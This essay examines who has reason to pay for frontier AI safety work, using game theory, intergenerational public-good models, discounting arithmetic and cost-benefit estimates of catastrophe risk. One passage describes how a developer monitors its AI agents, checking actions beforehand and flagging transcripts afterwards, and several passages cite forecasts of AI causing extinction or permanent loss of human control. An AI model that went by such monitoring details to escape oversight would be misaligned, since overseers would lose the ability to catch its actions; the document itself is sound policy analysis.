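# Self-interest, future generations and cooperation on frontier AI safety

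## Who pays for safety work, and when the return comes

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that build the most capable AI systems of their time. Safety investment is the money or computing power that such a company or a government spends, or the delay it accepts, to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning an event that kills most people or permanently ends human control. The investment comes first, while most of the return, a future with very capable AI, comes later and only if the dangerous period passes without disaster. Economists and AI researchers disagree about who has a motive to invest. Some see safety investment as a gift to later generations, which people will make only if they care about those generations. Others think that people alive today, and even companies that care only about profit, have enough at stake to invest for their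 own sake.

### What the work is and what it costs

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the danger of an AI system depends on its developer's choices: which safeguards against misuse the company builds and tests, how carefully it trains the system, how well researchers can inspect a model's inner workings, and whether it will withhold a model that shows warning signs. The only kind of safety work missing from this list is security, which means protecting models and the computers they run on from thieves.

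Testing and safeguards are now routine. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that tested new models in 2025, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. Monitoring AI agents at work is newer. At Anthropic, one system checks an agent's actions before they happen and another reviews them afterwards. According to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

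Much of this work needs computing power, or compute, that developers could use for other things. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of competing developers, divides compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Using a larger share for safety therefore means serving fewer customers or slowing capability research. Gan assumes that a developer at full speed puts half its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety.

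Real figures are scarce. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed public measures of compute use and gave a snapshot of the company's own. Safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is a share of research compute only, so it is not directly comparable with Gan's 5 percent of everything. IT之家 reports that Anthropic also cautioned that the percentage is a poor measure of total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, 1 percent of which is about $500 million.

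Extra compute for safety work can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces revenue without delaying new capabilities, while taking it from research delays them and gives safety researchers more time. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares the two in a scenario where full-speed development ends in catastrophe 75 percent of the time. Taking compute only from customers and doing most of the safety work early lowers that to 51 percent, within one percentage point of the best tested rule that also cuts capability research.

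Delay is probably the hardest cost to estimate. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes it from a company's perspective: customers expect delivery and the firm has already reserved computing capacity when a safety team asks for more tests. Sharma wants boards to work out how a 90-day delay would affect cash and pay before they approve a launch. The costs are larger for the whole industry. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on compute for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI research by AI systems by about a year. Delay is also more expensive than it looks, because chips keep accumulating in the meantime. In Gan's model of the race, the dangerous period lasts from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in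 every field. Halving a developer's research share lengthens that period only from 18 months to 22.

Delay also harms patients. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, but he also expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right about both, some people who are ill now would die because the delay postponed their cure.

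### Public goods

In economics, a public good is something, such as street lighting, that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A global public good has benefits that cross all borders, and an intergenerational public good has benefits that reach generations after the one that pays for it. A good can be both. In *Intergenerational Public Goods*, Sandler (2009) studies goods that are both and treats them as assets that, once provided, continue to benefit people who did not help pay for them.

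The absence of an AI catastrophe fits all these definitions. If no catastrophe happens, nobody can be excluded from the benefit. Public goods are prone to free riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. A country or company that spends too little on safety still enjoys whatever protection its rivals fund. But some safety work brings in revenue that the developer keeps. For example, a model that never deletes a customer's files is easier to sell.

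The definition of an intergenerational public good allows the generation that pays for it to benefit too. A dam built today, for example, protects both its builders and their grandchildren.

### Two games

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between racing (developing at full speed) and pacing (limiting capability to what safety measures can handle). For now, the payoffs include only commercial gains, not the danger, and A's payoff is listed first in each cell.

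| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If B paces, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by pacing. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and nothing by pacing. So A races whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Both racing is an equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone, even though each would get 6 if both paced.

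Now add the danger. Say each developer that races creates a risk that costs both of them 3.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| A races | 5, −3 | −2, −2 |

A now does better to pace if B paces (6 against 5), but still does better to race if B races (−2 against −3). Economists call this an assurance game, in which each side cooperates if it expects the other to. It has two equilibria, one where both pace and one where both race. A needs B to give a credible sign that it will pace, more than it needs B to make a sacrifice.

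The tables differ only in how much the danger harms a racer. With these numbers, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when that harm is below 2 and an assurance game when it is between 2 and 4. Above 4, pacing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The assurance game arises only if falling behind hurts more (4 here) than getting ahead helps (2). Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three ranges in a much fuller model in which two firms adjust their speed from moment to moment. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they focus on. At moderate risk both racing and pacing are possible, and at high risk only pacing is. For states, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar threshold, with a pause becoming a country's best response once the harm from catastrophe outweighs what it expects to win from the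 race.

A good part of the dispute over AI safety is therefore a dispute about which table describes the world.

### Three gaps

People who say that nobody has a reason to pay for AI safety may have any of three different problems in mind.

One problem is that people pay for safety work that benefits later generations rather than themselves. This problem goes away if they care about their descendants or live long enough to benefit.

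Another gap is between one actor and its rivals. Suppose the danger from one developer's racing is 1.5 for each developer instead of 3. A developer that races against a pacing rival gains 2 and bears 1.5 of the danger, while the rival bears another 1.5. Gan calls the rival's share the hazard externality, the danger from one developer's speed that falls on others. It would exist even if everyone involved lived forever and there were no future generations. In Gan's calibration, three racing developers get through the dangerous period in 18 months, while a limit that binds them all would extend it to 69. Anthropic's own position fits this pattern. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the company's filing for a public share offering that it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the industry does.

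Finally, a decision-maker has less to lose than the population the decision affects. In a catastrophe, an executive can lose a job, a fortune or at most their own life, while the public could lose billions of lives. Agreement among rivals does not close this gap. Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff and leaves out what customers gain and what everyone else could lose, so even the 69 months may not be what the public would choose.

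Company law can narrow this last gap a little. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally elect most of the board. The founders will hold a special share that has no economic rights but carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No one knows how much this would matter in a bad quarter. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test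 comes if the public benefit turns out to be costly.

Concern for future generations can leave the burden unevenly shared between countries, or even make it more uneven. Sandler looks at treaties on goods that cross both borders and generations and finds that rich countries tend to carry more of the burden than poor ones. If the rich countries also care about future generations, their share grows further. Their altruism narrows the gap between generations but gives other countries more room to free ride.

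### Pay now, collect after survival

The payoffs have the same pattern for every actor. The actor can pay k today for safety work. A catastrophe then happens with probability p if nobody pays, or p − d if somebody does. The actor collects a return worth V in today's terms if there is no catastrophe, and nothing if there is. Paying is therefore worthwhile when d × V is greater than k.

Fudenberg and Koh apply the same pattern to the profits of the firms in their model. Each future dollar is worth less because it comes later, and less still because a catastrophe may come first. The second discount depends on the hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe arrives given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.

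How much a delay reduces the value of a return depends on the discount rate, r, the yearly rate at which an actor marks down later gains and losses. A unit received in t years is worth 1/(1 + r)^t today. One unit a year for ever, starting after year T, is worth 1/(r(1 + r)^T). The figures below compare a return that starts after 10 years with one that starts after 60.

| Yearly discount rate | Starts after year 10 | Starts after year 60 |
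|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 3.9 | 0.03 |
| 3 percent | 25 | 5.7 |
| 1 percent | 90 | 55 |

The middle row is close to the discount rate that Gan assumes for AI developers. Waiting an extra fifty years divides the value by more than a hundred at 10 percent, but reduces it by only about two fifths at 1 percent.

In Gan's scenario, safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, so d is 0.24. If the return starts after year 10, an actor who discounts at 1 percent should be willing to pay up to about 22 units for that work, and an actor who discounts at 10 percent a little over 0.9. If it starts after year 60, the second actor should be willing to pay less than a hundredth of a unit. In Gan's milder case, the chance falls from 25 to 14 percent, and all these sums shrink by more than half. The sums count only the late return, but anyone who would die in the catastrophe would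 also lose the years in between.

This arithmetic does not include benefits to other people. The return on safety work can come late and still go to the person who paid for it, so a delay alone does not mean the work benefits only future generations.

### Who can collect

A 40-year-old who will live to 85 would collect a return that starts after year 10 for 35 years, from age 50. If the return is one unit a year for ever, its present value at a 10 percent discount rate is 3.9 units, and 3.7 of them come from those 35 years, so the person loses almost nothing by dying before the return ends. At 1 percent, the person gets about 27 of the 90 units, and the rest goes to people who come later. A return that starts after year 60 comes too late for this person at any discount rate. When the benefits of AI begin therefore matters much more to this person than whether they last for ever.

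A political leader with four years left in office collects neither return in that time, but does face the drawbacks of safety work: slower growth, annoyed companies and perhaps a rival state that pulls ahead. The catastrophe could also happen during the term. If the dangerous period lasts 18 months, as in Gan's racing case, the leader has a selfish reason to care about it, regardless of any return in year 10. The leader may well be alive in year 10, but that is a personal interest, separate from winning the next election.

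Shareholders are in a different position because they can sell. If buyers in year 3 expect profits from year 10 onwards, the share price already includes them, so a shareholder who sells then can profit from a return that is still seven years off. How far ahead a shareholder has reason to look depends more on the discount rate that buyers apply than on the shareholder's own lifespan. At 10 percent a year, returns after year 60 add almost nothing to the share price. Shareholders also gain only from what the company can turn into profit. A cured disease is worth far more to the patient than to the owner of the AI that helped find the cure, and in a catastrophe shareholders lose, as shareholders, only the value of their shares.

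Four views of who will pay build on these differences. The first treats AI safety as an intergenerational public good, like climate mitigation. On this view, each generation pays for protection that mostly benefits later ones, as in the economist Antonio Rangel's model of such goods, so it needs some motive beyond its own gain. The second holds that people alive today have reason enough to pay because of what they would lose themselves. In the economist Charles Jones's spending model, that potential loss is enough to justify large sums. The third holds that present self-interest favours speed, because each actor gains more from developing the technology early than it loses from its share of the danger. The fourth, argued by some economists, including Fudenberg and Koh, is that rivals can slow down together without altruism if each has enough to lose from a disaster and can see that the other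 is holding back.

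## The view that AI safety is an intergenerational public good, like climate mitigation

People who hold this view start with the number of people who would gain if humanity survives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support at least a billion people at a time. That would allow at least 10^16 future lives of normal length, or more than a million for every person alive now. If every life counts equally, people alive now account for less than a millionth of what is at stake.

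Bostrom writes about existential risk, the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out early or permanently loses most of its potential. A disaster that kills most people is not existential if the survivors can rebuild. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people and one that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 percent. Parfit thought going from 99 to 100 percent was much worse, because it also prevents the lives of everyone who would have been born later.

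The economic argument builds on this count. Even a large country that pays for safety captures only a small part of the benefit. Bostrom adds that a single world government would not solve the problem, because it would take account of everyone alive but not of future people, who make up nearly everyone who benefits. Future people would gladly pay enormous sums for a little more effort now, but nobody can trade with them.

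On these numbers, the gap between generations is far larger than the gap between countries. David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of the huge values others put on safety work, compares the two in *High risk, low reward*. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people merged with all the others, the number of people its government answers for would grow twentyfold. Counting future people as Bostrom does would multiply the world's population by more than a million.

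Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in the Australian government, set out the view more fully in the Giblin Lecture of May 2026, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh draws on *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six. Ord attributes more than half of that risk to unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals people do not want. He also observes that reducing existential risk combines two hard problems: getting countries to cooperate and making policy for later generations.

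In Leigh's lecture, the danger depends on how much dangerous capability and how much defence a society has built. Capability includes more powerful and autonomous models, and defence includes alignment research and monitoring. Leigh describes three forces that lead societies to build too much capability and too little defence. The first is an intergenerational externality, because people not yet born have the most at stake but cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. The second is that safety is a global public good, so each government has reason to hope that others will pay for it. The third is an innovation externality, because a developer keeps the profit from a more capable model, while much of the benefit of a safeguard goes to rivals and later generations. Leigh adds that nobody can measure the risk well and that politicians get little credit for preventing disasters.

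Only the intergenerational externality requires a moral premise. As Leigh says, it arises if we give weight to the wellbeing of people who do not exist yet. Leigh also cites estimates that people with no concern for future generations should still spend heavily on safety, so the lecture's case for safety does not depend only on that concern.

The discount rate matters a great deal to anyone who does give weight to future people. Economists often use 3 to 5 percent a year, which Leigh thinks is reasonable for income but not for lives. At 5 percent, Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today.

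### How well the public-good label fits

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), Blomquist, Siegel and fourteen colleagues at institutions in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere accept that AI safety has the main features of a global public good, including the temptation to free ride. They add that states may hold back on safety for fear that a rival will spend on capability instead.

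Their doubts are about the means of producing safety. Chips, research money and skilled people are scarce, and the owner of a testing tool can keep it private. Some safety knowledge also makes models more capable. A better way of inspecting a model's inner workings might help a company both catch dangerous behaviour and build a stronger model, so a government that fears its rivals may refuse to share it. Blomquist and colleagues think people can share some things, such as procedures for handling incidents, tests of safety properties and shutdown mechanisms, without much risk of making rivals' models more capable. Alignment research is harder to separate from work on capability.

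Critics also worry that calling AI safety a public good could obscure who is responsible for it. A few companies and states build the most capable systems, and they may find it easier to avoid blame if safety becomes everyone's duty. Poorer countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their development. Climate negotiators faced the same complaint and responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities".

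How badly a public good is undersupplied also depends on how contributions combine. For some goods, the total matters, and Blomquist and colleagues put common standards for assessing AI safety in this group because they need broad participation. For others, the outcome depends on the weakest contributor. If one careless developer can endanger everyone, extra spending by a careful one achieves little. For a third kind, a single success is enough, as when one laboratory finds a reliable way to verify that a system is safe and everyone can use it. A rich country or company might fund that work by itself because its own benefit could exceed the whole cost. So AI safety could be a global public good and still get generous funding in some areas.

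All of this concerns countries and companies that exist at the same time and, unlike generations centuries apart, can at least talk to each other.

### Why later generations cannot pay

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner described the difficulty in its starkest form in *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011) and called it the "pure intergenerational problem". It rests on three premises:

1. Generations follow one another without overlapping.
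2. Each can gain something for itself by passing larger costs on to later generations.
3. Later generations cannot reward, punish or bargain with earlier ones.

Suppose each generation gains 1 by skipping safety work, and the next generation loses 3 as a result. If every generation does the work, each ends up with 0. If every generation skips it, the first gets 1 and each later one gets 1 − 3 = −2. Every generation except the first would therefore prefer that all of them do the work. But each gains 1 by skipping it, whatever earlier generations did.

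The problem between generations is worse than an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma may meet again, sign a contract or retaliate, but a generation that suffers harm cannot bargain with or punish the generation that caused it. The first generation also gains nothing from general cooperation, so it has no self-interested reason to start. *Why we need future generations*, a philosophical paper that defends a form of direct reciprocity between generations, calls this obstacle the non-reciprocity problem, in which people alive now can free ride on their successors without fear of sanction.

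The least realistic premise is that generations do not overlap, since parents and children are alive together for decades. The philosopher Joseph Heath, discussing John Rawls's theory of justice, points out that a policy of investing nothing in later generations follows only in models without overlap. When generations overlap, the young have something to offer in return, because the old will need their help.

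The third premise can also be challenged. John Broome, in *Efficiency and future generations*, argues that the world could correct the inefficiency of greenhouse gas emissions without any generation making a sacrifice. People today leave their successors buildings, machines and natural resources as well as a polluted atmosphere. They could leave a cleaner atmosphere and somewhat less of everything else, so that later generations would in effect pay for the improvement. For AI, a government could borrow to fund safety work and leave the debt to later taxpayers, who would be glad to be alive even with the debt.

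That removes the cost but leaves the problem of motive. In a footnote to *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, the economist Antonio Rangel (2003) points out that a generation that will not invest in its successors without compensation also has an incentive to take the compensation and not invest. A purely selfish generation will run up the debt and skip the safety work.

### Rangel's model

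Rangel asks what would motivate a selfish generation to provide for later ones. In the model, everyone lives for three periods, first young, then middle-aged, then old. In each period, the middle-aged decide how much to spend on each of two goods. The forward good, such as scientific research, benefits only later generations. The backward good, such as a pension funded by today's workers, benefits only people who are old now. In the basic version, nobody cares about any other generation.

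The first case is a society that decides only about the forward good. The middle-aged already enjoy what their ancestors provided, and nobody can take it back. Anything their descendants provide will come too late to benefit them. Spending on the forward good would only make them poorer, so they spend nothing. Every later generation reasons the same way, so none of them spends on the good, even though the generations overlap.

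Pensions are different because the middle-aged will be old one day. They have reason to support today's old if they expect the next generation to support them for doing so and to refuse them otherwise. Under Rangel's rule, each generation pays a pension only to people who did their own duty in middle age. That duty includes withholding pensions from people who failed in theirs, so a generation that withholds a pension for this reason still receives its own, and one failure does not end the system.

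The forward good can come under the same rule. The middle-aged then receive a pension only if they supported the old and also paid for the forward good. They will do both if

V(w − b − f) + B(b′) ≥ V(w) + B(0)

Here w is a person's lifetime wealth, b is what they pay towards the pensions of the old, f is what they pay for the forward good, and b′ is the pension they will receive. V is the value to them of what they can spend on themselves, and B is the value of support in old age. The person must value what remains after both payments, together with a pension, at least as much as keeping all the money and getting no pension.

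Suppose a middle-aged person has 100, and each unit of spending is worth one unit of value. The rule requires them to pay 20 to the old and f towards a forward good, and they later receive a pension worth 30 to them. Someone who follows the rule ends up with 100 − 20 − f + 30 = 110 − f. Someone who pays nothing gets no pension and ends up with 100. The pension system can therefore support a forward good that costs each person up to 10.

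This condition does not depend on how much later generations benefit. A safety programme that costs 8 per person can get funding even if later generations gain only 9 from it, while one that costs 12 cannot, even if they gain a million. Rangel finds this somewhat counterintuitive, but it follows from the assumptions, because the people who pay receive none of the benefit and so its size cannot influence them. Bostrom's 10^16 future lives would therefore give a selfish generation no extra reason to pay.

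Rangel also models majority voting, with each period lasting a decade and taxes on workers funding the pensions. A worker in the last decade before retirement has one decade of contributions left to make and two decades of benefits to collect. Earlier contributions cannot be recovered, so this worker wants the system to continue. Such voters will also support a forward good if future support for pensions depends on it and the tax for it is smaller than what they still expect to gain from pensions. A constitutional guarantee of pensions would remove this motive, because people would receive them whatever they did for their successors.

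The model shows that selfish people could fund a forward good, but not that they will. In some of its equilibria, each generation pays pensions but spends nothing on its successors, and in others it doesn't pay pensions either. Cooperation also requires later generations to know a good deal about the past. Rangel cites a result by Venkataraman Bhaskar that cooperation can break down entirely in games of this kind if people can see only what the last few generations did. Rangel also sees little sign that voters connect pensions with the environment, though parents may well connect how they treat their children with how their children will treat them.

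Pensions would probably be harder to link to AI safety work than to climate mitigation. If a generation skips safety work and a catastrophe follows, there may be no younger generation left to withhold its pensions. If no catastrophe follows, voters would have to punish their parents' generation for taking a risk that did no visible harm.

Caring about one's descendants may solve the problem, depending on what people care about. If parents value their children's overall wellbeing as part of their own, and their children feel the same about the next generation, the family line acts like one person who lives forever, and the conflict between generations disappears. If people only value leaving some particular good behind, such as a clean river, they will pay for some of it, but less than would be best for all generations together. Rangel thinks the evidence, though unsettled, somewhat favours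 this weaker kind of altruism.

Shareholders get around the problem in another way, by selling their claim on distant profits. This helps investment in AI capability, which produces profits, but it does much less to help prevent a catastrophe, because nobody can sell a claim on the benefits of everyone's survival.

### Using a technology that may be dangerous

Rangel's selfish generation neglects something useful, but a generation with advanced AI may also do something harmful, because using a risky technology brings immediate benefits. Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational experimentation and catastrophic risk*, models the choice of whether to use such a technology.

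Each generation lives for two periods, and the young decide whether to use the technology, which would bring them a private gain. Nobody knows whether the technology is safe or dangerous. If it is dangerous, each use has some chance of causing a catastrophe that hurts both the young and the old. Each use without a catastrophe makes people more confident that the technology is safe.

Suppose the young gain 0.1 from using a technology, a catastrophe means a loss of 1 for each generation, and a dangerous technology causes a catastrophe 40 percent of the time. People think there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, so a single use has an 8 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Looking only at the present period, the young go ahead because their gain of 0.1 exceeds their expected loss of 0.08. The old also expect to lose 0.08 but gain nothing, so the two generations' combined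 expected loss of 0.16 exceeds the gain of 0.1.

Young people who look further ahead have a reason to hold back. If they use the technology safely, the next generation will be bolder with it, and today's young will by then be old and exposed to the danger. They may also hold back too much, because they ignore what later generations would learn from their experience. These effects work in opposite directions, and the model has many equilibria.

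The table compares selfish generations with a planner who adds up the payoffs of all generations. The percentages are calculated from Pitsuwan's formulas using the numbers above, with a unit of value in the next period worth 0.9 units now. Each percentage is the highest probability of the technology being dangerous at which the selfish generations or the planner would still use it.

| Damage from a catastrophe | Selfish generations | Planner |
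|---|---|---|
| Lasts one period | 17 to 39 percent, depending on the equilibrium | 40 percent |
| Permanent | 10 to 16 percent, depending on the equilibrium | 5.5 percent |

Selfish generations are too cautious when the damage is brief, since the planner would accept more risk in order to learn. They take too much risk when the damage is permanent, because later generations bear most of it. Different parameter values can change the result for brief damage, but for permanent damage the planner's limit is always lower than that of selfish generations under the formulas.

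This supports the intergenerational view, since an AI catastrophe would be permanent in the relevant sense. But Pitsuwan's periods each last half a lifetime, while the dangerous period of AI development in the racing case of Gan's model lasts 18 months. Nearly everyone who would benefit from speed during those months would also be exposed to the danger, so they would have much less opportunity to pass the danger on to a later generation.

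### How long the danger lasts

Bostrom's count assumes that humanity will have a very long future if it survives the present danger. Thorstad tests that assumption in *High risk, low reward* with a model in which every century of human life has the same value and carries the same 20 percent risk of extinction. In that model, humanity can expect only about four more centuries' worth of value. Removing a tenth of this century's risk adds just a tenth of a century's worth, because humanity would still face the same risk in every later century.

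In this simple model, the action would be worth the same if the risk were 2 percent per century. Removing a tenth of a high risk saves more people from extinction this century, but their future has a lower expected value, and the two effects cancel exactly. So believing that the danger is high and lasting does not make safety work more valuable.

Reducing risk can be worth much more if the danger is high now and soon falls to a very low level. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. The next table shows the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, measured in centuries of human life at today's value. In the table, the risk is 20 percent per century while the dangerous period lasts.

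| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1 percent per century | Later risk of 0.1 percent | Later risk of 0.01 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 percent chance of dying every day. One faces the risk for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever they do.

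The intergenerational view needs some reason to expect that the danger will end. One possible reason comes from a growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which people value extra consumption less as they become richer and spend more on safety until the risk approaches zero. Thorstad objects that the model makes consumption the source of the danger, when the main worry is new technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally between consumption and safety, which conflicts with the intergenerational view's central claim that they spend too little on safety. Supporters of the view need either a different reason to expect the danger to end or some way to correct the underspending.

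AI itself might provide the reason, since a well-behaved and very capable system could help people manage all the other risks. Thorstad mentions this possibility in a footnote and leaves it aside, so the paper does little to settle the matter for AI. Someone who accepts all of Thorstad's arithmetic can still put an enormous value on getting AI right if they expect AI to end the danger within decades, but not if they expect one dangerous technology to follow another.

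Thorstad (2023) concludes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that existential risk is a problem of coordination between generations. If later generations neglect safety, they waste much of the present generation's spending on it. A generation that cares about the distant future therefore also has to care about how its successors will behave.

### What the payers gain themselves

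An AI catastrophe would harm the people who are paying for safety work now, so safety work is not purely a forward good. Rangel extends the model to goods that give the payers some direct benefit. Even without a link to pensions, the payers then fund some of the good, stopping when another unit would cost them more than it benefits them. This is still less than would be best for all generations together.

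In the earlier pension example, a pension worth 30 is worth nothing if a catastrophe comes first. In the milder of Gan's two scenarios, safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe from 25 to 14 percent. For the middle-aged person in the example, that reduction is worth 11 percent of 30, or 3.3. Even a completely selfish person would therefore support a programme that achieved it at a cost of up to 3.3 per person, or more if they also valued staying alive.

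Defenders of the intergenerational view can reply that the present generation receives only a small share of the benefit of its safety work. The share depends on how long the danger lasts. In Thorstad's simple model, with a constant risk of 20 percent per century, a fifth of the benefit of this century's work falls within this century. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1 percent per century, the share is about one part in 800. By Bostrom's count, which leaves out any later risk, people now alive receive less than a millionth of the benefit.

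Selfish people who receive only a tiny share of the benefit will spend much less than would be best for everyone who might ever live. But they decide by comparing their own gain with their own cost, and the number of unborn people changes neither. By Bostrom's count, a millionth of the benefit is still the lives of 8 billion people, so selfish people may spend a great deal on safety even if it is far too little from the point of view of later generations.

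## The view that people alive today have reason enough to pay

Governments use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on saving lives. Officials put a money value on a small reduction in citizens' risk of death and approve a measure if that value exceeds the cost. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They conclude that the US government should spend far more on preventing these disasters, even if it gives no weight to future generations.

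Proponents of this view leave future people out of their argument for two reasons. First, many voters do not accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if later generations never existed. Second, with 10^16 lives at stake, that premise implies that a government should demand almost any sacrifice from people alive today for a tiny reduction in the risk, and any democratic government that tried this would lose its voters' support.

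### The risk to one American

Shulman and Thornley count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least 5 billion people, whether or not the survivors recover. They take three estimates from Toby Ord for the next hundred years: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

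A 17 percent risk of catastrophe over ten decades is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.85 percent a decade. The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people would kill any given person with a probability of at least 5/9. Multiplying the two gives each person a 1.03 percent risk of dying in such a catastrophe. The average American's risk is slightly lower, at about 1 percent, because some Americans will die of other causes first. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

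AI accounts for more than half of this. Applying the same steps to Ord's 10 percent for AI alone gives about 0.6 percent. That may somewhat overstate the risk of death, because Ord's figure also includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI.

### How the estimates have aged

Ord published these figures in 2020. His figure for AI combines a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20 percent chance of disaster if it arrives. Later forecasts differ. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate short-term predictions, put it at 9 percent. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed at least a tenth of humanity, a lower threshold than Shulman and Thornley's.

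The gap is much wider on AI alone. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. In a large survey of AI researchers, half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent outcome at 5 percent or more, but Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the survey framed its questions.

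The newest panel, surveyed between May and June 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, considered much smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70 percent. These estimates are evidence that forecasters take harm from AI seriously, but they provide little evidence about the chance of losing 5 billion people.

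Estimates of when the risk will arrive have probably changed more than estimates of its size. Shulman and Thornley admit in a footnote that the most dangerous years for AI may be more than a decade away, in which case spreading the risk evenly over time overstates it for this decade. Current proposals assume that the danger is much closer. For example, the cap on capability research that Larsen and Dean analyse would start in January 2027. If half of Ord's 10 percent falls within the coming decade, each American has a 2.8 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in that period, nearly three times the original figure for all three causes.

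### What the package costs and what it buys

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package of measures for the US government and add up rough costs.

| Part of the package | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic preparedness in the Biden administration's 2023 budget, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors waterways and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
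| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They round the total up to $400 billion and assume that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. No experiment could confirm this. To make it plausible, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand.

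They price the benefit using the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Economists estimate it from surveys, from the extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs and from what people spend on things like smoke alarms. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million in 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

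A fall of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost now and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year, the highest rate that US agencies use, reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved belong to Americans already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion, which exceeds the $400 billion cost.

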